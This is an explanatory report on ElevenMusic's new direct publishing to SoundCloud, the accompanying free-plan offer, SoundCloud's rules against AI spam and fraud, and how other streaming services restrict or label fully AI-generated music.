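# Publishing AI-generated music from ElevenMusic to SoundCloud

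## What ElevenLabs and SoundCloud announced

On November 5, 2026, the audio AI company ElevenLabs and the music streaming service SoundCloud announced that users of ElevenMusic, ElevenLabs' consumer music app, can publish the songs they make to SoundCloud from inside the app. ElevenMusic generates a complete song from a prompt, which is text, lyrics or audio that describes what the user wants. Anyone with a SoundCloud account can upload recordings, whereas services such as Spotify get their music mainly from record companies and distributors. Songs published from ElevenMusic carry a tool tag, which names the tool that made them. The companies also offered subscribers to SoundCloud's Artist Pro plan three free months of ElevenMusic Pro, the app's paid plan.

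Much of the industry has been moving the other way. Mehta wrote in TechCrunch's *ElevenLabs now lets users publish AI-generated music directly on SoundCloud* that streaming services seem more inclined to label AI music and help listeners filter it out, and that the music site Bandcamp bans it.

Before the change, a user who wanted an ElevenMusic song on SoundCloud had to export it, download the file and upload it by hand, as O'Brien explained in *You can post AI music straight to SoundCloud from ElevenLabs* for The Verge. Users can now publish a finished track directly from ElevenMusic to SoundCloud without handling a file. This saves a few minutes per song, which adds up to considerable time for someone who releases dozens a month. Users can also still download a track and take it elsewhere, according to *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*, an ElevenLabs guide to its music tools (White,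 2026).

SoundCloud's chief executive, Eliah Seton, said that SoundCloud was the first platform to bring ElevenMusic songs directly to fans outside ElevenMusic. SoundCloud had already connected several other AI tools to its upload system, and on October 21, 2026, Moises, a maker of AI software for musicians, announced a partnership that lets artists move songs to and from SoundCloud (Moises, 2026). The November deal added a tool that can write, sing and mix an entire song.

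### From prompt to public track

ElevenLabs documents the first half of the process on its own pages. The fullest description of the second half is a general SoundCloud help page on integrations, which dates from May 2026 or earlier and does not mention ElevenMusic, so the details may differ slightly in practice.

ElevenMusic turns a few words about a mood, genre or story into a finished track with vocals, lyrics and production. In May 2026 AI Musicpreneur, a site about making music with AI, reported that this takes 30 to 60 seconds. Users who want more control can write their own lyrics, upload a track they have already produced, or remix another member's song. White also describes a conversational co-writer named Muse and an editor named Composer, which regenerates a single section of a song and lets the user compare takes side by side.

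When the song is ready, the user chooses Save to SoundCloud. According to SoundCloud's *DAW & AI Integrations*, a pop-up window then prompts the user to sign in to SoundCloud or open an account, and to connect that account to the tool. The user enters basic information about the track and clicks export. The track appears in the user's SoundCloud account, where the user can still edit it and its details.

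According to SoundCloud's developer documentation, a user who connects an account to an outside app allows it to upload tracks, create playlists and otherwise act on the user's behalf. The companies do not explain in their help pages how much of that permission ElevenMusic uses. A cautious user would treat the link as continuing access to the account.

The tag needs no action from the user. O'Brien reported that songs published directly from ElevenLabs carry a label that makes their AI origins clear. In a press release about an earlier group of AI tools, SoundCloud promised similar tags, which would automatically show the tool used to make a directly uploaded song, such as "Made with Tutti". Because the tag depends on direct publishing, a song that a user downloads and then uploads by hand would not have one.

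It is unclear from the press reports and help pages whether an ElevenMusic song becomes public as soon as the user clicks export. White describes saving a track to SoundCloud, while Mehta and O'Brien describe publishing it. SoundCloud accounts can also hold private tracks.

### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks

"AI music" covers recordings made in very different ways, which need to be distinguished before asking how a streaming service should treat them. In a fully AI-generated track, a model produces the music and any vocals from a prompt, with no human performance at the track's core. In an AI-assisted track, human performers or producers take the lead and use AI for particular parts or tasks.

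If a user asks ElevenMusic for a slow soul ballad about a missed train and publishes the result, that track is fully AI-generated. This is true even if the user wrote all the lyrics, because the lyrics are part of the prompt and the model still performs the song. The definition concerns the recording, not who wrote the words.

If a band records a song, uploads it to ElevenMusic and replaces the bridge with a generated string section, the song is AI-assisted because humans still lead the recording. A producer's work is also AI-assisted if they use AI only to split a recording into stems (separate layers such as the vocals or the drums).

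A singer might upload a rough demo and let the model rebuild everything except the tune. No human performance remains, so the track counts as fully AI-generated under the definition, although the singer may well disagree. ElevenMusic can produce both fully and partly AI-generated songs, and listeners cannot tell which they are hearing from a tag that names only the tool.

### ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative

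ElevenLabs became known for AI-generated voices before releasing its first music model, Eleven Music, in August 2025. In a press release on Business Wire, the company announced partnerships with Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent record companies, and Kobalt, a music publisher. There is still a dispute over what such rights holders should receive when companies train models on their music.

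The consumer app appeared in Apple's App Store on April 1, 2026, and ElevenLabs launched it more widely at the end of the month with more than 4,000 independent and emerging artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic, a new AI music generation platform* pointed out that the app's name is easy to confuse with that of the model released in August 2025. The app runs on ElevenLabs' models. A newer model came out a month after the launch, and Mehta describes it as able to switch genres mid-track and handle more complex vocals. By June, ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI* named Music v2 as the model behind all of the company's music products.

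ElevenLabs said in TechCrunch that users had created over 25 million tracks with its models. That figure includes everything the models produced, so it is little indication of how many songs users finished or released. *Download ElevenMusic (free) for iOS and Web App* (Roques, 2026) reports more than a million songs a month for the app alone.

ElevenMusic is also a small streaming service. It has playlists, artist pages and weekly charts, and members can publish songs there and earn money when others listen to or remix them. Until November, a song on ElevenMusic reached only the service's own users unless its maker uploaded the file elsewhere. The deal gives members an audience outside the app.

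ElevenLabs sells a second music tool inside ElevenCreative, its platform for content creators, studios and developers, which also covers voiceover, sound effects and video. The music tool is typically used to make soundtracks for advertisements, podcasts or games, but like ElevenMusic it can also generate songs with vocals. ElevenMusic has tools for reworking and sharing a finished song, while ElevenCreative has tools for fitting it to a larger project.

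Save to SoundCloud is available only in ElevenMusic. People who make a track in ElevenCreative must move the file to SoundCloud manually. To use the feature, ElevenCreative subscribers need a separate ElevenMusic account and subscription, according to ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenMusic?* Credits from an ElevenLabs plan do not work in the ElevenMusic app.

ElevenLabs also describes the permitted uses of the two products differently. White says music from ElevenCreative is licensed for nearly all commercial use cases. In June, ElevenLabs described the primary use of ElevenMusic as personal music creation and community. The difference hardly matters to a hobbyist who wants friends to hear a song, but it matters much more to someone who hopes to earn money from the song on SoundCloud.

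### SoundCloud and its paid plans

Because uploads are open, SoundCloud's catalogue is larger and more mixed than those of its rivals. TikTok (2025) put it at over 400 million tracks from over 40 million artists when it announced a partnership with the service in May 2025. In an interview with 6AM Group, *SoundCloud CEO talks all-in-one artist subscriptions, superfans, AI and more*, Seton said that about 100 million of the tracks are also on Apple Music or Spotify. More than 300 million others are DJ sets, remixes, live recordings, podcasts, and work by hobbyists and by new artists looking for an audience. Seton attributed 85% of listening time to this second group.

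If all 25 million of ElevenLabs' tracks arrived on SoundCloud at once, they would enlarge its catalogue by about 6%, a noticeable but not overwhelming increase. They would land in the part of the catalogue where unknown musicians already compete for attention.

SoundCloud makes money from both listeners and musicians. Listeners hear advertisements or pay for the Go and Go+ subscriptions. Musicians can use a free Basic plan with limited features or pay for more. Fast Company (2025) reported prices of $39 a year for the Artist plan and $99 a year for Artist Pro. Artist Pro, which works out at $8.25 a month, includes unlimited uploads, distribution (delivery of a track to several streaming services through one intermediary) and monetization, according to SoundCloud. SoundCloud's *Artist & Artist Pro Subscriptions* describes Artist Pro as a plan for established artists with large communities.

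In November 2025 SoundCloud also stopped taking a 20% cut of the royalties it pays for streams, and it left subscription prices unchanged. Its income from these musicians has since depended more on subscriptions, which gives it a reason to add extras to Artist Pro. Free months of another company's software are a cheap extra if that company bears the cost.

### The free offer

The offer gives Artist Pro subscribers three months of ElevenMusic Pro, which regularly costs $9.99 a month. Mehta reports that the plan allows up to 1,000 generated songs, 500 stem splits and five custom styles or vocals per month. "Per month" probably applies to all of these limits, since ElevenMusic Pro already had a monthly song allowance in May 2026, but the wording is slightly ambiguous.

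| | Per month | Over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Songs generated | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Stem splits | 500 | 1,500 |
| Custom styles or vocals | 5 | 15 |
| Regular price | $9.99 | $29.97 |

The offer is thus worth about $30, or roughly a cent per song if a subscriber uses the whole allowance of 3,000 songs in three months. Few will, since that is about 33 songs a day, and playing them all would take 150 hours at three minutes each. Most users generate many versions of a song and keep one or two, so the allowance is best understood as room for trial and error.

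The Pro allowance also appears to have grown. In May, AI Musicpreneur listed it as 400 generations a month at the same price. But that figure may not be directly comparable with the current one, because each of those generations could produce up to four variations.

SoundCloud distributes such offers through a programme called Member Benefits. Under the general rules in *Member Benefits*, a subscriber logs in, opens Artist Studio, selects Benefits and picks the offer. Depending on the partner, the subscriber then receives a promotional code or goes straight to the partner's website. The subscriber will need an ElevenMusic account, even if they already have an ElevenLabs account.

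The same rules limit the offer to paying subscribers, which excludes anyone on a trial of Artist Pro. Each account can normally claim a benefit once, on a first-come, first-served basis. Subscribers normally cannot combine a benefit with other promotions or apply it to past purchases, so a musician who already paid for ElevenMusic Pro should not expect a refund. Some benefits are unavailable in certain countries, and SoundCloud can withdraw any of them without notice.

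The published terms for this offer do not specify whether the plan renews at a charge when the three months end, and SoundCloud refers questions about billing and cancellation to the partner. Revolut, a financial app that gives its customers a trial of a different ElevenLabs plan, tells them to enter card details and to cancel during the trial if they do not want to pay. ElevenMusic Pro may not work the same way through SoundCloud, but subscribers should read the terms on the redemption page before entering a card number. If the plan renews at the regular rate, it will cost $9.99 a month.

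The two companies had made a similar offer in the spring of 2026, when SoundCloud's *Highlighted deals* included three free months of ElevenLabs' Creator plan, with a stated saving of $66. The November offer is worth less than half as much, but it comes with an app that connects directly to SoundCloud.

### What the companies left unsaid

Neither company has said whether either is paying the other. Even without payment, SoundCloud can offer its subscribers another perk, and ElevenLabs can promote its app to people who already pay for music software. The public statements are consistent with a simple exchange of these benefits, a fee for each new ElevenMusic subscriber, or a payment from ElevenLabs for access to SoundCloud's audience.

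The companies have not announced a limit on the number of songs that one person may publish through the new route either. The limit of 1,000 songs a month applies to generation, and Artist Pro allows unlimited uploads, so under the published terms a subscriber could send all 1,000 to SoundCloud. A thousand such subscribers would produce a million songs a month, about as many as Roques reports for all of ElevenMusic. People who upload in bulk to collect royalties might do this, though ordinary musicians would not be expected to. SoundCloud acted against AI-generated spam on November 17, twelve days after the announcement. Hypebot's *SoundCloud Says AI Slop Has No Place on Its Platform* (2026) contrasted that move with SoundCloud's embrace of AI music tools.

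It is also unclear whether users of ElevenMusic's free plan can publish directly. White lists Save to SoundCloud as a feature of the app without tying it to a paid plan. AI Musicpreneur reported in May that the free plan allowed five generations a day, or about 150 a month, so the answer affects how much music could reach SoundCloud.

Publishing a song on SoundCloud does not necessarily make it eligible to earn money. As of June 2026, SoundCloud's *Distributing and Monetizing Content Made with the Help of AI* listed 18 AI services whose output the company could approve for distribution or monetization, and ElevenLabs was not among them.

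## The case for open publishing with rules against abuse

SoundCloud accepts AI-generated music but penalizes specific abuses of it. On November 17, 2026, the company announced new rules against them, and its chief executive, Eliah Seton, defended the approach in an open letter. Bandcamp objects to any fully AI-generated track, while SoundCloud and ElevenLabs think a service should focus on how people use the technology.

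### The argument for openness

Seton distinguished in the letter between people who use AI as a creative tool and people who use it to deceive listeners or manipulate the system, according to the news site Infobae. That distinction does not depend on how much of a song a model produced. Supporters of this view can point out that a drum machine does the work of a drummer, yet streaming services do not remove songs that contain one. SoundCloud endorsed similar reasoning in 2024, when it signed the principles of AI For Music, an initiative backed by Universal Music Group, the largest record company. The signatories hold that technology has long supported human expression and that AI will amplify human creativity if people apply it sustainably, as Hypebot reported at the time.

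The companies also argue that beginners need somewhere to start. SoundCloud said when it added a group of AI tools in 2024 that making music had traditionally required specialized tools and training, and that AI would open it to millions more people. Seton described the ElevenMusic deal similarly, saying in a statement that Mehta quoted that it would give artists new ways to experiment, share their work and build an audience. First uploads are often poor, whatever tools their makers used, and SoundCloud does not require them to be good. If it screened uploads for quality or method, it would turn away some of the people who most need an open service.

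On this view the harm comes from fraud, and volume matters mainly because it makes fraud easier. Venable (2026), a US law firm, argued similarly in September that the central risk is how abundance changes incentives. A person can now generate thousands of tracks at almost no cost, so a scheme that earns a few cents per track becomes worthwhile. They can then use bots to play the tracks, or publish them under a misleading artist name. Under pooled royalties, where a service divides all listeners' money by each track's share of plays, fake plays take money from honest musicians. A rule against bots and false names would not affect a hobbyist who uploads ten generated songs and uses neither.

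Venable also cites a streaming service that said in April 2026 it had identified most plays of AI-generated tracks as fraudulent. This finding supports SoundCloud's view that fraud is the main problem, but it also suggests that a service that banned such tracks would lose relatively few genuine plays.

Finally, an open route helps the platform learn which songs are AI-generated. Seton wrote that SoundCloud works with more than ten approved AI partners and shows how a track was made only when one of them supplies the data. ElevenLabs knows when its model generated a song, while an AI detector working from the audio alone can only estimate whether a song was generated. If SoundCloud banned generated songs, some users would presumably upload them anyway without disclosing their origin. However, honest users are the most likely to take the tagged route, since anyone who wants to pass off a generated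 song as their own performance can avoid it.

### The first AI partners

SoundCloud reached this position gradually. Its earliest AI partners, Fadr, Soundful and Voice-Swap, built an upload button into their own software. In November 2024 SoundCloud added six more, which Music Week's *SoundCloud unveils AI-powered partner integrations* listed:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tuney | Remixes and edits music, and generates new tracks |
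| Tuttii | Remixes licensed music |
| AIBeatz | Generates beats that users can customize |
| TwoShot | Creates custom samples |
| Starmony | Helps singers, rappers and fans make music |
| ACE Studio | Generates sung vocals from notes and lyrics |

SoundCloud called all six tools "assistive". The word fits a tool that makes a sample for a producer, but it fits less well for Tuney and for ACE Studio, which supplies a lead vocal without a singer. SoundCloud was therefore connecting generative tools to its upload system two years before the ElevenMusic deal, although none of the six is described as making a complete song from a single prompt.

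Much of the current approach, including the automatic tags, was already in place. SoundCloud also arranged for all its AI partners to have access to content identification software from Audible Magic and Pex, which compares audio with known recordings, so that rights holders would receive credit and payment. This software can catch a song that reuses an existing recording, but not an original song generated by a model.

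### The dispute of May 2025

SoundCloud changed its terms of use to cover AI in February 2024. The change drew wide attention only in May 2025, when musicians noticed that the wording seemed to let the company train AI on their uploads. Futurism's *Training Season* discussed the clause alongside the tools SoundCloud had been promoting. SoundCloud had recommended one of them, Starmony, as a quick way to produce tracks and keep a large share of the royalties. Paine, in *SoundCloud revises terms and conditions after AI row*, pointed out that the timing was also bad for SoundCloud because British musicians were campaigning over AI and copyright in a data bill then before Parliament.

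Seton answered in a letter that SoundCloud published on May 14, 2025. He wrote that the company had never used artists' content to train AI models, did not build generative AI tools and did not let others scrape its catalogue for training. He said the 2024 change was meant to cover recommendations, search, playlists, content tagging and fraud prevention, but conceded that its language had been too broad and had caused confusion.

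He then promised new terms under which SoundCloud would not use uploads to train generative models that aim to replicate or synthesize a user's voice, music or likeness unless that user had explicitly opted in. That same week, Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against unlicensed AI training, had called opt-out systems, which include a musician's work until the musician objects, hugely unfair to musicians. Music Business Worldwide's *SoundCloud ‘fixes’ AI policy following backlash* suggested that critics might see the change as a major victory.

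It was a real concession, but the revised terms were narrower than the letter. They kept a sentence in which users agree that their content may train AI "as part of and for providing the services". In November 2025 SoundGuys argued that this left a loophole, because SoundCloud had ruled out models that imitate a particular musician but had not clearly ruled out a general-purpose music model. The best reply is Seton's flat statement that the company does not build generative tools, though that describes SoundCloud's practice rather than what users have permitted under the terms.

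The revised terms made the narrower promise only to musicians who upload directly. They also barred both SoundCloud and third parties from any AI training without authorization on music that other rights holders own or control and that arrives under separate agreements, which is how record companies usually supply it.

SoundCloud's terms for outside developers are stricter. They bar apps from using uploads accessed through its API to train or develop AI. Without this rule, connecting a SoundCloud account to ElevenMusic could look like a way for ElevenLabs to collect training material. However, a partner may have a separate agreement with different terms, and SoundCloud's agreement with ElevenLabs is not public.

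### From Moises to ElevenMusic

After the dispute, SoundCloud could present consent as part of its case for AI. In a June 2026 podcast interview with the musician Ari Herstand, Seton discussed ethically trained models and explained why SoundCloud refuses to monetize fully AI-generated songs, according to the episode's description (Herstand (2026), *Has SoundCloud Cracked Superfandom and AI Music?*). Moises likewise described itself as "ethically trained" when it announced its partnership with SoundCloud in October. When ElevenLabs announced a licensing deal with Universal in September, it committed to AI music that is built responsibly, respects human artistry and lets artists share in the value (ElevenLabs (2026)). In *Guilt-free AI?*, McEvoy (2026) asked what such language means in practice and how musicians can know whom to trust. Even when a rights holder has licensed recordings for training,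 whether a generated song should sit beside human recordings is a separate question.

Moises is an easy partner to defend. CelebrityAccess' *Charlie Puth Becomes Chief Music Officer At Moises AI* (2026) reported that its users can separate the vocals and instruments in a recording, detect chords and try out other arrangements. Puth, a singer and producer, said on his appointment that AI done right is not here to replace musicians. Most of these functions start from an existing recording, so their output is usually AI-assisted under the definition given earlier.

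Moises technology can also generate music, however. Recording software from the guitar maker Fender now uses it to generate tracks from a text prompt, according to Sound On Sound's *Fender Studio Pro 8.1*. SoundCloud also has integrations with Google's Flow Music and with Hook, a platform for remixing songs. By the time it added ElevenMusic, SoundCloud was working with tools for practice, remixing and generation under one policy. That range gives it a practical reason to base its rules on conduct. A rule based on the tool would have to treat a musician who used Moises to isolate a bass line the same as one who used its technology to generate the bass line.

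### Seton's letter of November 2026

The letter appeared in Billboard and on SoundCloud's site. Its best-known line is "AI slop has no place on SoundCloud", where slop means low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Seton did not propose removing all AI music, and he named Moises and ElevenLabs as recent partners.

He also wrote that SoundCloud has no general label for AI music because fully AI-generated tracks are hard to identify and to distinguish from AI-assisted ones, and because standards for labels and detection are still developing. Outside the partner integrations, SoundCloud combines technology, internal processes and policy to assess what users upload.

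This admission strengthens his case against a ban. If SoundCloud cannot reliably tell the two kinds of track apart, a ban on fully generated tracks would catch some innocent musicians and miss some of its targets. But the admission also weakens his case for relying on rules against abuse, because SoundCloud needs the same ability to enforce its own rule against passing off AI work as human and to refuse payment for fully AI-generated songs.

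### The new rules, clause by clause

SoundCloud put the rules into its Community Guidelines and changed its terms of use to match. The February 2024 version of the *Community Guidelines* already prohibited impersonation, misleading information and spam, but had no section on AI. The new version has one section on excessive uploads and another on AI abuse. Infobae describes both in detail.

SoundCloud may impose upload limits, extra reviews or other measures on anyone who uploads what it considers too many files. Users may not re-upload removed material or open several accounts to get around the limits. These rules appear to apply regardless of how the recordings were made, so they could affect a DJ who uploads twenty years of live sets in a weekend.

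SoundCloud's rules on AI abuse prohibit mass-producing nearly identical tracks to inflate income, so the uploader's purpose matters. A user who publishes several ElevenMusic variations of a song so that friends can pick a favourite has uploaded near-duplicates, but has not mass-produced them for money. Someone who publishes 400 versions of the same rain-and-piano track under different titles is a much clearer case of abuse.

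**Artificial activity.** Users may not increase plays, followers or comments with AI or other automation. This rule covers audience activity, so it would apply equally to a musician who made music without AI but paid for bots.

Users may not copy another artist's voice or work without permission. The rule still allows models that singers build of their own voices and remixes that the original artist has approved. SoundCloud's earlier help page on European law, *Creators and the EU AI Act*, similarly prohibits unauthorized or misleading voice clones.

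SoundCloud prohibits users from presenting AI-generated work as human and from creating fake artist profiles. An invented singer with a generated portrait, a false biography and a catalogue of ElevenMusic songs would clearly break this rule. It is harder to judge a user who uploads a generated song under a stage name and does not mention AI. That user has not lied, though many listeners will assume that a person sang the song. On the same help page, SoundCloud prohibits content that intentionally misleads listeners about its origin, and it encourages creators who have disclosure duties under the EU's AI Act to describe their work as AI-generated.

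SoundCloud can respond to abuse by removing the material, withholding or reversing payments, and suspending or closing accounts. Infobae, citing Digital Music News, reports that the terms of use also let SoundCloud recover payments connected with the abuse. Without that power, a fraudster could withdraw the money before anyone noticed and abandon the account.

Before November, SoundCloud could already suspend or close an account, with or without notice, if it judged that the user might have broken its rules. *Gebruiksvoorwaarden (Terms of Use)* (2026), a page that tracks changes to SoundCloud's terms, reproduces this provision from the August 17 version. The new rules include more detail about what could lead to suspension or closure, and give SoundCloud a more specific basis for taking money back.

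### Does ElevenMusic support artists or replace them?

In his 2025 letter, Seton summed up SoundCloud's position as "AI should support artists, not replace them", and added that any use of AI tools on SoundCloud would continue to reflect this. A song made entirely in ElevenMusic leaves no part for a drummer or a singer, which is difficult to reconcile with that position or with the principles SoundCloud signed in 2024, which state that music with true meaning cannot exist without "the direct creative contributions of people".

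SoundCloud's best reply is that people who use ElevenMusic are also artists. A nurse who writes lyrics after work and has no band can use the app to finish a song. This doesn't replace a band, because the nurse was never going to hire musicians. Writing the lyrics, rejecting a dozen versions and reworking the second verse are all creative choices.

This argument is persuasive for the nurse but much less so for someone who types "sad country song" and publishes the first result, and both can use the direct route. It also assumes that people who generate songs would otherwise have made no music. Some would have paid a singer or producer, and neither company has published evidence of how many.

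SoundCloud can also reply that it refuses to monetize fully AI-generated songs, which answers the financial part of the objection better than the rest. If it applies that policy consistently, such songs will not take royalties on SoundCloud from competing musicians. They can still take listeners' time, though, and unknown musicians who upload to SoundCloud often want an audience before a few dollars in royalties.

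A musician who adopts the tools takes a different risk. O'Brien remarked that the free offer would let Artist Pro subscribers experiment with generative AI and potentially alienate their fans. Seton's defenders could readily accept this, because listeners who dislike generated songs can stop following the artist if they can see the tag, and SoundCloud need not decide for them.

### How many uploads are too many?

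The new rules set no numerical limit on uploads. SoundCloud decides what quantity is excessive, and Digital Music News noted that this gives the company wide discretion. The free offer lets a subscriber generate 1,000 songs a month. A musician who read about both in the same month could reasonably wonder whether 30 or 300 uploads would be safe.

One reason to avoid a fixed upload limit is that legitimate users upload very different amounts. A singer might release one song in a month, while a small label moving its back catalogue might upload several hundred recordings in a day, so a limit low enough to stop a spammer might stop the label too. Spammers would also keep each account just below any published limit. And the allowance of 1,000 songs mostly covers drafts that users will never publish.

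A published limit can reduce spam even if spammers adapt to it, which weakens the argument about evasion. A spammer who stays just below 50 songs a month publishes far less than one who uploads 1,000. The spammer could open more accounts, but SoundCloud prohibits that anyway. Exceeding the limit could lead to a review by a person at SoundCloud rather than an automatic penalty. Honest users could then plan around the limit, and the label could still explain itself.

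TechRadar's *'Great music is made by people'* reported that Mikey Shulman, chief executive of the rival song generator Suno, announced a forthcoming policy on downloads in 2026. The policy would make mass distribution to streaming services harder without affecting the vast majority of users. ElevenLabs controls its direct publishing feature, so it could similarly set a monthly limit on songs sent to SoundCloud while letting people generate as many drafts as they like. The limit would not stop a determined spammer from downloading the files, but it would at least keep direct publishing from becoming the fastest way to upload songs in bulk.

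### Who decides what counts as slop?

Hypebot raised this question on November 23, six days after Seton's letter. It accepted that a producer who uses AI to separate stems has little in common with someone who uploads thousands of synthetic tracks to manipulate royalties. It was concerned about the cases in between, such as an artist who releases dozens of AI-assisted compositions, an experimental musician who publishes hundreds of generative sketches, or a producer whose largely AI-generated tracks find a genuine audience.

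SoundCloud's rules are a better way to judge these cases than the word "slop". The producer with the genuine audience breaks none of them by being popular, as long as the plays are real and the producer does not pretend that a human band made the tracks. The artist with dozens of compositions is probably safe too, since the pieces are neither near-duplicates nor part of a scheme to inflate income. In both cases SoundCloud can decide without judging whether the music is any good. This is a considerable strength, because moderators can investigate bot traffic but have no comparable way to establish that a song is worthless.

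The experimental musician is in a more difficult position. Generative sketches are often similar on purpose, because the small changes between versions may be the point of the work. If the musician earns almost nothing from them, the rule on near-duplicates should not apply. The rule on excessive uploads might still apply, because according to Infobae it depends only on quantity, so the musician's purpose would be no defence. Hypebot warned that overly aggressive moderation could punish the experimentation that made SoundCloud valuable, and such moderation would affect musicians like this first.

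SoundCloud also has a commercial interest in these decisions. It sells unlimited uploads to the same people whose uploads it may judge excessive, and it promotes the tools that let them produce so many. Hypebot called this an uncomfortable balancing act but stopped short of calling it hypocrisy. That seems fair, because SoundCloud has commercial reasons both to welcome AI musicians and to remove spam, which costs money to store and drives away listeners.

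A good appeals process would help the experimental musician more than a better definition of slop would. Under the 2024 guidelines, SoundCloud normally sent a written warning with a statement of reasons, and could suspend or close an account after more than two warnings. It could skip the warnings if it considered an account dedicated to the violation, but the user still received reasons and a chance to dispute the decision. If that procedure also covers upload limits and withheld payments, a musician with 300 unusual sketches has a reasonable chance to explain them. The new rules were less than three weeks old in early December 2026, so it was too early to judge how SoundCloud would use them.

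## The case for restricting or banning fully AI-generated music

SoundCloud penalizes uploaders who deceive listeners or manipulate plays. Several other services restrict or ban fully AI-generated tracks even when the uploader has done neither. Deezer and YouTube keep them available but recommend them less or pay less for them, and Spotify limits some of them in similar ways. Bandcamp banned fully AI-generated tracks in January 2026, and Tidal will start deleting them on December 9.

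These services similarly argue that generated tracks make working musicians harder to find, divert money from them and leave listeners unsure whether they are hearing a person. They disagree about whether limits on promotion and payments can prevent that harm or whether the tracks must be removed.

### Spotify's limits on recommendations

Spotify's position is the closest to SoundCloud's. When Spotify announced AI rules in September 2025, it said it would leave decisions about AI to artists while protecting them from spam, impersonation and deception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotify says it removed millions of ‘spammy’ AI-generated music tracks* (2025).

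On October 20, 2026, Spotify said it had dropped more than 50 million tracks from listeners' personalized recommendations since the start of the year because it considered them slop or spam. Mediasat pointed out that the tracks are still on the service, so anyone who searches for one can play it. Spotify identifies them using listener behaviour and feedback, upload patterns, metadata (a track's descriptive information) and outside AI detectors. Its editors also keep such tracks off their playlists.

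Spotify justified the change by saying it had examined songs that people skipped, ignored or rejected, and saw a clear pattern of listeners turning away from slop and spam, according to Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026). Spotify also says complaints have since fallen. Because this justification is based on how listeners respond, a generated song that people play to the end could presumably stay in recommendations.

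Spotify has also deleted more than 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules. It first gave this figure in September 2025, covering the previous twelve months, and repeated it unchanged in October 2026, although a spokesperson said deletions had continued. Some reports confuse the two figures. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) presented both as October announcements and described the 75 million as AI tracks. Spotify called them "spammy tracks", which could include spam made without AI. It would be wrong, for several reasons, to add the figures and conclude that Spotify deleted 125 million AI tracks.

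Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put its AI Persona badge on artist profiles that it believes do not represent a real person. Uploaders can declare such a persona, or Spotify can apply the badge after reviewing the profile's name, identity and images. If Spotify applies it, the uploader is notified and can appeal. Music from these profiles stays out of algorithmic and editorial recommendations unless a listener follows the artist, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. Spotify said listeners had told it they disliked discovering that a seemingly human artist was AI-generated.

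The company says the badge is "not about how the music was made". A producer who plays every instrument but uses a generated face and biography could therefore receive it, while someone who generates every note but publishes under their own name and photograph would not. This makes sense if the aim is to stop people from inventing musicians rather than to limit AI music. It also fits Spotify's 2025 promise, quoted in MusicRadar's *This change is about strengthening trust across the platform*, not to down-rank tracks because an artist disclosed how they were made.

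Spotify still pays for fully AI-generated tracks. Since 2024 it has required every track to reach 1,000 streams before earning royalties, and it says tracks that are probably AI-generated are ten times more likely to miss that threshold. The rule discourages people from uploading thousands of songs that each get few plays, but it doesn't affect a generated act with a large audience, such as Breaking Rust, which had around 700,000 monthly listeners in October.

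Engadget accused Spotify of trying to benefit both from hiding slop and from adding generative features of its own. Spotify is working with Universal and the independent music company Believe on a tool for making remixes with AI, and TechRadar's *Tidal says it’s ‘banning’ AI music from December* reported that the remix and covers feature would arrive in 2027. Spotify can reasonably argue that nobody need be deceived about whose song a remix is, because it starts from a recording people already know and the company is building the tool with rights holders. That defence is weaker for Spotify's claim to promote human artists, since listeners have limited time and will spend some of it on remixes made by software. Spotify could also answer much of the criticism by letting users switch off tracks it has already identified as slop, an option it had not offered by October.

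### Deezer's filter

Deezer, a French streaming service, bases its rules on how a recording was made. It has tagged fully AI-generated tracks since June 2025 and keeps all of them, whatever their quality, out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. According to Simpson's *Slop of the pops*, chief executive Alexis Lanternier said this kept the tracks' effect on the royalty pool minimal while being open with listeners.

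Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations helps protect pooled royalties because tracks that a service never recommends usually get few plays. Deezer can therefore protect most of the pool without refusing to pay for AI music. It withholds payment only for fraudulent streams, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026).

In October 2026 Deezer promised to let users filter out all AI-generated music by the end of the year. A month later, Engadget's *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (2026) reported that Deezer had already added the filter, so some users may have it before the deadline. The filter hides tracks without deleting them.

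A filter suits a divided audience. In a Deezer survey cited in 97.1 The River's *Tidal is first major streaming service to ban AI music*, about 41% of Americans wanted all AI-generated music screened out of their listening. Deezer has an interest in that result, but even taken at face value it supports a filter better than a ban, because a filter gives those listeners what they want without deciding for everyone else. However, a filter can hide only the tracks that Deezer has identified, so a listener who turns it on may still hear generated music and will have less reason to suspect it.

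### YouTube's decision on subscription royalties

On December 4, 2026, YouTube announced it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts on YouTube and YouTube Music. Waleed Diab, who runs its business development for recorded music, wrote that artists, songwriters and music executives "want to be paid fairly for their work", as quoted in Music Feeds' *YouTube Cracks Down On AI-Generated Music In Major Win For Human Artists*. The two services together have more than 150 million subscribers, so the decision affects a large amount of money.

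YouTube leaves the tracks up. Diab told Billboard that fully AI-generated songs could still earn advertising revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *YouTube Restricts AI-Generated Music Payments With New Detection Tools To Protect Artists* (2026). To earn it, they must meet YouTube's general monetization rules, which Engadget's *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue* sets out. The rules require original and "authentic" content and exclude mass-produced or repetitive material. Someone who makes one careful song and a video to go with it might qualify, but a channel that publishes fifty similar songs a day probably would not.

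YouTube is also changing its recommendations to favour human-made music and reduce the spread of low-quality AI tracks, though fully AI-generated songs could still appear in editorial playlists. A third measure lets participating artists find AI-generated imitations of their singing voices and request their removal. YouTube had already extended its AI labels to songs on YouTube Music in October.

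YouTube has not explained how it will decide whether a track is fully AI-generated, which is the largest gap in its policy. Diab told the Financial Times that artists who use AI as an aid to writing or production will still receive subscription payments, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *YouTube taie banii pentru muzica făcută integral cu AI*. That leaves open how YouTube would treat a generated song with an added human backing vocal, or a song with human-written lyrics and entirely AI-generated audio. Until YouTube publishes its criteria, musicians who work this way cannot know whether they will receive subscription money.

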